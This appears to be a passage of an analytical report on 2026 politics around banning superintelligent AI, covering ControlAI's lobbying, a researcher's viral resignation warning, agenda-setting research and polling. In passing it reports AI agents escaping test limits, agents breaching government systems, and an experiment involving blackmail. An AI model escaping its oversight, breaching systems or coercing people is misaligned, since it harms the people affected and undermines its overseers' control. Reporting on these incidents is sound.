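The government said the bill was not the right approach, though Figueiredo reported that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, had already said in a written answer that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

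Ministers had instead argued for limited regulation. In February 2026 the government told the Lords that it would legislate "where necessary", without stifling innovation or making Britain less competitive (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026)). After the letter to Burnham, ministers left more room for a change of policy. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which didn't rule out a ban or promise any new law.

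The measures that followed dealt mainly with testing and preparation for accidents. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced stronger cyber defences and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He said the government couldn't rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products, and pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models. These measures could help officials recognise a dangerous system and limit the damage from it, but they wouldn't stop a company from building one.

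#### Burnham's change of emphasis

Burnham gave a much stronger warning on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham said humans had to remain in control of AI, according to *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), which reproduces the exchange.

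He wants other countries to agree on four principles. People should be able to control AI systems and intervene when they go wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from people who would misuse it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during the G20 presidency, and that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

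None of the principles bans superintelligence, but a system that nobody could control would break the first one, so a government that enforced it strictly would have to stop companies from building one. Burnham also called AI that improves itself without human direction a dangerous tipping point. Sobel's bill would make automated AI research a crime, whereas Burnham has so far asked companies to be open about such research and let experts check their work.

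Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and technology committee, questioned whether the companies would cooperate. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that even some people in the industry now wanted governments to intervene. Companies may welcome intervention in general but still resist having to publish embarrassing information.

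#### Did the lobbying change the government's position?

ControlAI clearly put a ban before Parliament. It wrote the bill, helped draft the earlier amendment and built a group of supporters before the July incidents. It is much harder to show that ControlAI changed what the government did.

Burnham attributed his warning to the AI Security Institute and to his conversations with AI companies and other leaders, without mentioning ControlAI or the MPs' letter. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Burnham didn't become prime minister until July. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the *Financial Times* as saying AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him then. Tom Ough, a commentator at UnHerd, thought it had taken the Institute's letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to make Burnham take AI so seriously.

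Politicians don't always say who influenced them, and years of briefings may have made MPs readier to press Burnham on the subject. The government did adopt one of the letter's aims by making AI a priority for the G20 presidency. But Burnham could have done that anyway, since the summer's incidents and the companies' own warnings also gave him reason to. The evidence suggests that ControlAI influenced backbenchers' proposals, but doesn't show that it influenced ministers' decisions.

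### Other countries

ControlAI has tried the same method abroad. lgonza reports that one staff member in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and that several hearings on superintelligence followed. That is at least three times as many meetings per staff member each month as in Britain. Canadian lawmakers may be easier to reach, or ControlAI may have learned from its British campaign. It has since started campaigning for a prohibition in Canada and begun meeting parliamentarians in Germany.

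In the United States, ControlAI used the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time staff to brief 18 members of Congress and people at more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says the group has also given a draft bill to offices in both parties. No Republican had joined Sanders and Casar in introducing their bill, so giving an office a draft does not mean its member will sponsor a bill.

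The European Union regulates the most capable AI models but doesn't ban superintelligence. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits particular uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, which is almost exactly the threshold for the pause in the American bill. The EU requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of such models and to report serious incidents, but not to stop developing the models.

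Australia has also chosen testing, a position close to the British government's, although AI agents had breached government systems in Australia as well as the United States. The Australian minister Andrew Charlton said his government's AI Safety Institute was already examining the world's most powerful models, and argued that safety and innovation went together.

Miotti argues that a national ban must come with an international policy, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. He wants countries to start with bilateral agreements, but these would address the objection about China only if both China and the United States took part. Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his position with Burnham's.

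In China, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI would "always remain under human control", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). Responding to Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" for disrupting international cooperation on AI. Xi's words sound like Burnham's, but he may have been predicting that humans will keep control rather than promising to stop any system that threatens it.

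## Did television and social media put a ban on the political agenda?

The biggest burst of coverage, in September 2026, came too late to put a ban on the agenda. Sanders and Casar had already announced their bill, and Sobel presented his on the day the coverage began. The coverage probably led many more politicians to speak about the danger, but most asked for regulation rather than a ban.

### How researchers study agenda-setting

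Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the first well-known test of agenda-setting during the American presidential campaign of 1968. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also measured how much attention nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes gave to the same issues. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) reported a correlation of 0.97 between how much the news emphasised the issues and how important the voters judged them to be, where 1 would be a perfect match.

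That result covered only a few broad issues in one town, and it can't show who influenced whom. Editors may have covered what voters already cared about. Events such as the Vietnam War may also have made an issue important to editors and voters at the same time.

Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder dealt with this problem by changing the news. In an experiment they published with Mark Peters in 1982, residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news on several days of the same week. The researchers added stories about weaknesses in American defences to one group's broadcasts and kept such stories out of the other group's. Viewers who saw the added stories ranked defence sixth among eight national problems beforehand and second afterwards. The other group's ranking hardly changed. The researchers assigned viewers to the groups at random, so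 the added stories are the best explanation for the difference.

For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White tested the effect outside the laboratory by persuading 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them decide when certain articles would appear. A few outlets at a time prepared articles on the same policy area, and the researchers chose at random which of two weeks to publish them in. They then compared discussion on Twitter in the two weeks. Publication led to about 13,000 extra posts on the policy area over the week, equal to 63% of an ordinary day's total. If a few small outlets can do this, a story that most national outlets carry at once could presumably do much more.

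Politicians respond to coverage too. Stefaan Walgrave, Stuart Soroka and Michiel Nuytemans compared Belgian news in the 1990s with the business of parliament and government. In *The Mass Media's Political Agenda-Setting Power* (2008), they found that coverage influenced parliament more than government, and newspapers had more influence than television. A member of parliament can ask a question the day after reading an article, but a government usually needs much longer to change a policy.

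The evidence about September 2026 is weaker than the evidence from these experiments, because nobody can assign a researcher's resignation to a random week. The order of events can't prove that coverage had an influence, but it can rule one out if the supposed effect happened before the coverage.

### From a thread on X to television

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after about four months there. He had worked at OpenAI from 2023 until he moved to Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI, and wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their work "could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

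Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. So the story is not a clear example of social media setting the agenda for the press.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control, though he thought the risk from current models was low. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says his reply made the warning far more explosive. Hubinger was responsible for the problem Coxon described and, unlike a departing employee who may have a grievance, still worked at Anthropic. Other researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI soon posted in support, as did Alex Turner,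 who had left Google DeepMind in June.

By the next evening, Coxon's post had more than 70 million views, according to PBS News Hour. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) put the figure at over 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September.

These figures overstate how many people read the warning. X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can account for several views, and many people scroll past without reading. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, said that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, which the view count can't establish.

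Television took up the story within a day. PBS News Hour interviewed Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, which had broken the story. Media researchers call such influence between outlets intermedia agenda-setting. Coxon spoke to CNN, Wired, Time and Axios that week. The conservative site The Daily Wire describes an interview with Bret Baier on Fox News, and The Megyn Kelly Show's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) presents his appearance on 10 September as his first long interview since resigning.

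The coverage also reached people who don't follow technology news. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and Forlini, who reports on AI, got a message from a friend who covers the arts asking what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse". Nobody appears to have published the number of articles, the total television audience or a measure of search interest for that week, so view counts are the main evidence of the story's reach.

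### Did the warning wake up lawmakers?

Miotti, whose group ControlAI wrote the British bill, claims that Coxon's warning "caused lawmakers the world over to wake up" to the threat from superintelligence. The dates support this for some lawmakers, but not for those who had proposed a ban.

In Washington, Sanders and Casar had announced their bill five days earlier. In London, Sobel had written that he would table his in September, and at 13:17 GMT on 8 September Figueiredo reported that Sobel would present it that day. Three hours later, Time published an article on both bills, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). According to PBS, Coxon resigned that night. At least one major magazine had therefore treated a ban as a serious political proposal before his warning appeared.

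Parliamentarians had also begun to react to the summer's incidents. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked about the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could Coxon's warning have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill | No |
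| 4 September | Commons committee writes to the AI minister about escaped agents | No |
| 8 September, daytime | Sobel presents his bill; Time covers both bills | No |
| 8 September, night | Coxon announces his resignation | – |
| 9–10 September | Cruz, Kelly, Luna and other members of Congress call for action | Yes, and several referred to it |
| By 10 September | Darren Jones calls for a treaty | Yes, his letter discussed the warnings |
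| 11 September | More than 70 MPs and peers ask Burnham to back a ban | Possibly |
| 23 September | Sanders introduces his bill in the Senate | Only its timing or wording |

Some coverage obscured this order. The Associated Press reported that Sanders agreed with Coxon and would "soon introduce" a ban, without mentioning that he had announced it the week before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted a Labour MP's proposed ban on "out-of-control" models as part of the political response to Coxon. If he meant Sobel's bill, it came before the resignation. Readers of either article could easily conclude that the warning had produced the bills.

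#### What members of Congress asked for

The effect on what American politicians said is much clearer. On 11 September, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by AI company employees and included lawmakers who rarely say much about regulating AI.

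Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on the ABC talk show *The View* that he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it "highly concerning", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. The warning reached him through social media, and his reaction reached the public through television and then newspapers. Many of his colleagues posted their reactions directly on X instead of going on television first.

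Most of the lawmakers used the warning to support plans they already had. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called it "exhibit number 739" for passing his bill requiring a kill switch in AI systems. Lori Trahan pointed to the FRONTIER Act. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were already writing a bill, which Thune had discussed with Reuters in July.

Newer proposals included a special session of Congress on AI, from the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna, and a bipartisan select committee, from the Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego. Of the members Solender or Reuters named, only Sanders and Casar called for a ban on superintelligence. The warning seems to have moved the danger up the political agenda without making a ban the usual response.

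It also did not change the legislative timetable much. Solender noted that the House had only four more days of business before the election, and that its Republican leaders planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 instead. A senior Democrat on a committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of the people who made them.

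The reaction also became more partisan. On 10 September Trump said he was not concerned about AI causing human extinction but was worried about losing to China, according to The Indian Express's *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*. Two weeks later Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described Republicans in Congress dismissing the warnings as a way for AI companies to make money. Getting an issue onto the agenda also gives opponents a reason to take a position, and some Republicans who might have ignored a ban now had a reason to oppose it.

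#### What changed in Britain

Jones's appeal is the best British example of a direct effect. City AM reports that the researchers' warnings prompted it, and according to Mondaq he argued that governments had to step in whether or not the warnings were genuine. But he asked for regulation rather than a ban. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes his proposal as a treaty between many countries to regulate the development of superintelligence.

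It is less clear what prompted the MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham on 11 September. Miotti presents their letter as a result of Coxon's warning because it came three days afterwards. But it also came three days after Sobel's bill was introduced, about when a campaign group would normally ask supporters to endorse its bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) notes that ControlAI itself published the letter.

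ControlAI had spent almost two years building a list of sympathetic parliamentarians, so it could have collected 70 signatures quickly without Coxon. The warning may still have persuaded some people to sign, or made newspapers more willing to report the letter. Early drafts and the date of each signature would help settle this, but neither seems to be public. The government refused to support the bill before Coxon's post and was still refusing a week after it.

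### From politicians and campaigners to the press

Journalists also take their subjects from politicians. Perrigo, for example, could hardly have written his Time article about a growing push to ban superintelligence if nobody had proposed a law. The bills then gave journalists covering Coxon's resignation something concrete to report about what governments might do. Articles about it in Fortune and Axios, as well as The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, all mentioned Sanders's plans.

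This fits the political scientist John Kingdon's account of policymaking in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), in which advocates develop solutions in advance and wait for an event that draws attention to the matching problem. On this view, the warning could have helped a ban without causing anyone to propose it. Sanders used the warning this way on 9 September, when he quoted the researchers' fears and cited a poll supporting his bill.

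Campaigners had also been paying to publicize the subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes how they recruited online video creators. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 such projects by April and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew about 8,000 views in total over 2025 and early 2026. One video it paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science series *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

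A more frightening title, with no new reporting, brought one video about AI a much larger audience. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped when its title mentioned "blackmail". After he changed the word to "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper, it drew 10 million views.

These videos may have prepared some viewers for Coxon's warning, but there is no evidence of how many people saw both. The campaigners also had not made extinction a leading public worry. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction below job losses and harm to human relationships.

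### Why this warning and not the earlier ones?

Other researchers had said much the same as Coxon and attracted far less attention. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to products. His post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg, who collected these figures, counts at least four earlier resignations or joint statements of this kind since 2023. Coxon's post had 150 million views, about 25 times as many as Leike's.

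Geoffrey Hinton's warning in May 2023 shows that a warning can have political influence without a large number of views. Hinton, who was far better known than Coxon, told the New York Times that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. His interviews came between the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. That November, the British government hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and set up what is now the AI Security Institute. Hinton was one of many influences on those decisions, and the release of ChatGPT had already made governments pay attention to AI.

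In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their promotional interviews brought the argument for stopping superintelligence to a wider audience. The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October with its celebrity signatures. Attention had faded by March 2026, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast episode with Soares, assumed that the public had moved on.

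The book and the Statement may have had more effect on people who were already interested in policy. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), written by someone who had signed an open letter for an international prohibition, made the case to Labour Party supporters. The House of Lords debated superintelligence on 29 January 2026. The peer who opened the debate mentioned ControlAI and a remark Demis Hassabis had made at Davos the previous week about supporting a pause (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The debate took place more than seven months before Coxon resigned, and neither it nor the letter depended on a viral post.

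Coxon told Wired that his warning spread because of its timing, citing recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests. Forlini agrees that these gave people a concrete example of AI getting out of control. Lichtenberg gives more weight to opposition to data centres. In February and March 2026, three separate sets of polls or tracking data showed this opposition becoming a majority view, so by September many Americans already disliked the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue in the midterms.

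Both explanations are plausible, but one case isn't enough to tell them apart. Coxon's warning differed from Leike's in several other ways, including the newspaper exclusive, Hubinger's reply and the blunt wording. Chance may also have contributed. Lichtenberg describes Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A few early reposts by popular accounts can start one. Cascades can spread false claims as easily as true ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

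### How much AI news is about losing control?

No one appears to have published an analysis of how much AI coverage in autumn 2026 was about loss of control. Researchers measure this with a content analysis, in which they collect a sample of articles and record each one's subject using fixed rules.

Older content analyses suggest that AI's risks used to be a minor subject in newspapers. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, found that 30 years of New York Times coverage of AI had consistently been more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of it had grown in recent years. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), by Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Tsai and Su Yeon Cho, examined five newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Business and technology were the main topics, and benefits came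 up more often than risks.

Companies also strongly influenced what journalists covered. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analysed 760 articles from six British news outlets in 2018. They reported that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and that a third of the sources came from industry, about twice as many as from universities.

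All three analyses predate ChatGPT and the incidents of 2026, so their results may no longer hold. Stories about extinction can also dominate the news for a week but make up only a small part of the year's coverage, most of which may be about products, share prices and jobs.

### Is extinction coverage just hype?

Critics say that warnings of extinction advertise AI by making it seem immensely powerful. This suspicion was stronger than usual in September because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares publicly at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, accused Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, of taking an "alarmist approach" before the sale.

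Coxon had little reason to promote Anthropic. He left two months before he would have received any of its shares, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His warning could also have cost Anthropic money, because investors who might like to hear that a product is powerful probably don't want to hear that its maker has no plan for controlling it. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, demanded that the company pause its share sale until someone had investigated the claims.

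But even a sincere warning can help a company, by attracting investors who expect powerful AI to be profitable or by leading to rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse safety campaigners of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. These groups aren't neutral either, since they want fewer restrictions on their backers.

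The complaint that Coxon offered no new evidence is harder to answer. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman pointed out in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his claims weren't new, and that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over similar concerns. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz said he had given no examples of negligence that anyone could correct, and warned that the resulting fear would lead to "terrible policy". Forlini thought his message had some value but objected that he hadn't proposed any law. Because his thread didn't ask for any particular measure, it could support a kill switch, a select committee or a ban equally well, which may help to explain why lawmakers drew such different conclusions from it.

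The Daily Wire complained that national coverage left out how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. That was a fair criticism of some reports, but Axios published the detail the day after he resigned. His time at OpenAI, where he helped build the model GPT-4o, is also relevant to his credibility because he accused both companies.

Another objection is that stories about extinction take attention away from harm AI is already doing. News outlets have limited space, and most people can follow only a few issues at a time. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy, said the money flowing to the opposing camps had polarised policymakers while the effects of AI on civil rights needed more attention. Gary Marcus considers cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks, but told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone.

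The autumn's politics only partly support this objection. Data centres, which affect people now, remained a prominent election issue for the two months after Coxon's warning, and the House leadership gave them time that it didn't give to superintelligence. Extinction coverage evidently didn't displace every present-day concern, but it could have displaced less visible ones, such as biased hiring software or government surveillance, which had no ballot measures to keep them in the news.

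## Did public opinion change as coverage grew?

Americans became much more negative about AI between April 2025 and March 2026. The surveys that asked the same question before and after the burst of coverage in September 2026 found no clear further change. No pollster appears to have repeated a question about banning superintelligence before and after that coverage, so this evidence is about views of AI in general.

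### What the repeated surveys found

Quinnipiac University has asked American adults three times whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 44% in April 2025, 55% in a poll of 1,397 adults conducted between 19 and 23 March 2026, and 53% in a poll published on 30 September. The last poll's sample of 1,202 was interviewed between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

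For two independent polls with margins m₁ and m₂, the margin on the difference is about

√(m₁² + m₂²)

Quinnipiac's margins of error were ±3.3 points in March and ±3.5 in September, so a shift between the two polls smaller than about 4.8 points (√(3.3² + 3.5²)) could be sampling error. The two-point fall is well below that threshold.

The 11-point rise before March, by contrast, would exceed the margin of error on the difference even if the 2025 poll had a margin of ten points, which would mean a sample of only 100 to 200 people. Seven points of the rise match a fall in the share with no opinion, from 18% to 11%, and the other four match a fall in the share expecting more good than harm, from 38% to 34%. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities also rose, from 56% to 70%, and the share expecting more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%.

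Gallup (2026) found a similar change in its annual survey with Bentley University. Attitudes to AI had improved for two years but became less favourable in 2026, especially among young adults. The clearest recorded decline in opinion came before the summer's incidents and Jacob Coxon's warning of 8 September.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed many of the same people twice in 2026. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports the first survey, of 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March. The second survey, between 16 June and 19 July, had 1,320 respondents, 1,241 of whom had also answered the first.

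Views of AI's effect on the country and demand for regulation barely changed between the two surveys. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points, the largest shift on any AI question Annenberg repeated. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) also reported a rise that July.

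Only one of these series has polls from shortly before and shortly after Coxon's warning. In August, Reuters and Ipsos found that 36% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society. The figure was 39% in a four-day poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That poll had a three-point margin of error. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points, so the three-point rise could easily be chance.

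| Source | Opinion | First reading | Second reading | Change in points | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 (1,397 adults) | +11 | About ±5 if the 2025 sample was of similar size |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same | 55%, March 2026 (1,397 adults) | 53%, September 2026 (1,202 adults) | −2 | ±4.8 |
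| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42%, February–March 2026 (1,330 adults) | 39%, June–July 2026 (1,320 adults) | −2.4 | ±4.8 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65%, February–March 2026 (1,330 adults) | 68%, June–July 2026 (1,320 adults) | +2.5 | ±4.7 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centres in their area | 49%, February–March 2026 (1,330 adults) | 61%, June–July 2026 (1,320 adults) | +11.8 | ±4.9 |
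| The Straits Times | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 (1,277 adults) | +3 | About ±4.2 if the August sample was of similar size |

The news report described the 39% as the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. This is weak evidence that opinion changed, because if they had asked every month and opinion had never moved, the seventh reading would still have had about a one-in-seven chance of being the highest.

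#### What the flat results can rule out

Neither poll shows a clear change, but opinion may still have shifted. Quinnipiac's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, so the autumn's coverage could have raised the expectation of harm slightly, or by more if opinion had first improved over the summer. The Reuters/Ipsos result is compatible with anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven.

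Few polls on AI are large enough to establish a three-point rise. The two polls being compared would each need a margin of error of about 2.1 points, which takes roughly 2,100 people in a simple random sample, or about 3,600 with weighting like Annenberg's.

Both polls would also have missed a surge of alarm that faded within a week, because Reuters and Ipsos finished polling 12 days after Coxon's post and Quinnipiac started interviewing 16 days after it.

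Quinnipiac also asked about daily life, which is a poor measure of what Coxon was warning about, because someone could come to believe that AI might kill everyone and still find it useful at work. In September, Quinnipiac asked directly about human survival, and 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten it. There is no earlier result for that question. In March, 38% were very concerned about AI in general, and in September 38% were very concerned about the threat to survival, but because the questions were different, this doesn't show that fear of extinction stayed the same.

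Even after weeks of stories about extinction, 52% of respondents in the September poll were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own.

#### Did the same people keep the same views?

Interviewing the same people twice makes smaller changes detectable, because the quirks of a particular sample are mostly present both times and cancel out. If a person's two answers have a correlation of r, the margin on the change becomes

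√(m₁² + m₂² − 2r·m₁·m₂)

If two surveys each have a margin of error of 3.5 points and their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the change between them is 3.5 points instead of 4.9. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) gives results for the 1,241 people who answered both times. Their opposition to data centres rose by 12.5 points, give or take 3.6. The share wanting more regulation rose by 3.4 points, with a range from −0.3 to +7.1, so a small real increase is quite possible.

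Individuals changed their minds more than the totals show. Many people moved in each direction on AI's effect on the country, and the moves nearly cancelled out. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64 on that question and 0.55 on data centres. A correlation of 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers, and 0 would mean the first answer didn't help predict the second. The correlations are still too high for most people to have been guessing, though views on a ban may be less stable.

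Annenberg's figures also help show whether the parties are moving apart, which single polls couldn't do. Between spring and summer, opposition to local data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The gap narrowed from 18 points to 15, but the margin of error on that change is about ten points, so it doesn't show that the parties are converging, and there is no sign that they are separating either.

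#### Bans on other uses of AI

University of Maryland researchers have repeated survey questions about narrower rules on AI. In 2024, 84% supported prohibiting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, in political campaigns, and 83% supported requiring labels on any deepfakes shared publicly. The researchers report that support for both rules had moved by no more than a few points a year later.

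Measured support for a treaty on autonomous weapons fell from 81% to 74%. The fall is probably real, since the difference between two samples of about 1,200 people would have a margin of error of roughly four points. Support for banning a dangerous use of AI evidently doesn't have to rise as people hear more about AI, although both surveys predate the coverage of 2026.

### Comparisons that only look like trends

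Comparing polls by different firms can give a misleading trend. Annenberg found that opposition to an AI data centre in people's own community rose by 12 points, to 61% in the summer. Quinnipiac had found 65% of adults opposed in March 2026, so comparing that poll with Annenberg's summer figure would suggest a fall. The levels differ partly because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and 30% did so in the spring. Only about 11% took no side in Quinnipiac's poll.

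Polls on the pace of development are just as easy to misread. In March 2026, 57% of the 6,594 people surveyed by the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) said AI was moving too fast. The Economist and YouGov found 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC found 64% among 2,140 adults polled between 24 and 28 September, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The rise in the spring and the fall just after Coxon's warning may not reflect changes in opinion, because Blue Rose recorded 15% as unsure and AP-NORC almost nobody. There is also no earlier AP-NORC figure here for comparison.

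Even figures from the same pollster may not be comparable. Annenberg's spring release reported that 72% of independents thought the government had done too little on AI, compared with 61% in its summer release. The figures differ because the summer release also counted people who hadn't given a party as independents. When Annenberg recalculated the spring figure using the summer definition, it was also 61%.

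### When did Data for Progress ask about the ban?

Coxon's warning can't explain the 68% support for the Sanders-Casar proposal, because Data for Progress almost certainly finished most or all of its interviews before he gave it. The firm released its results on 9 September, one day after Coxon resigned, as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports. The sponsors had announced the bill on 3 September.

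The exact field dates don't seem to be public, but the firm's usual speed narrows them down. In March, Data for Progress (2026) took three days to survey 1,251 likely voters about AI through a web panel, and the September sample was only slightly larger. Coxon posted on the night of 8 September, so to capture much of the reaction, the firm would have had to question voters overnight, weight their answers and publish within a day. The interviews could have started earlier if the sponsors shared their proposal before announcing it.

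This excludes only one burst of coverage. By early September, voters could have read about OpenAI's escaped agents, its new model Astra and the bill.

News from 2026 probably did not create the majority, since YouGov in 2023 and the Future of Life Institute in 2025 had already found majorities for stopping some kind of AI development. The wording of the polls differs too much to show whether support rose.

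### Why a rise would not prove a media effect

A monthly poll can't separate the effects of events that happen so close together. If the Reuters/Ipsos figure had jumped by ten points between August and 20 September, Coxon's warning would have been only one possible cause. Astra's release, the Sanders-Casar announcement and Dario Amodei's call for slower development all came within ten days, and candidates were campaigning on data centres.

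It is harder still to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the events behind it. Very few people saw an AI agent break into a company's systems. Most who knew about it had learned of it from journalists, social media or other people. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If those people became more worried, the companies' words, the reports of them and the choice of headline all contributed, and a trend can't show how much each did. It would help to compare them with people in a country where the same events happened but journalists barely reported them, but no such country exists.

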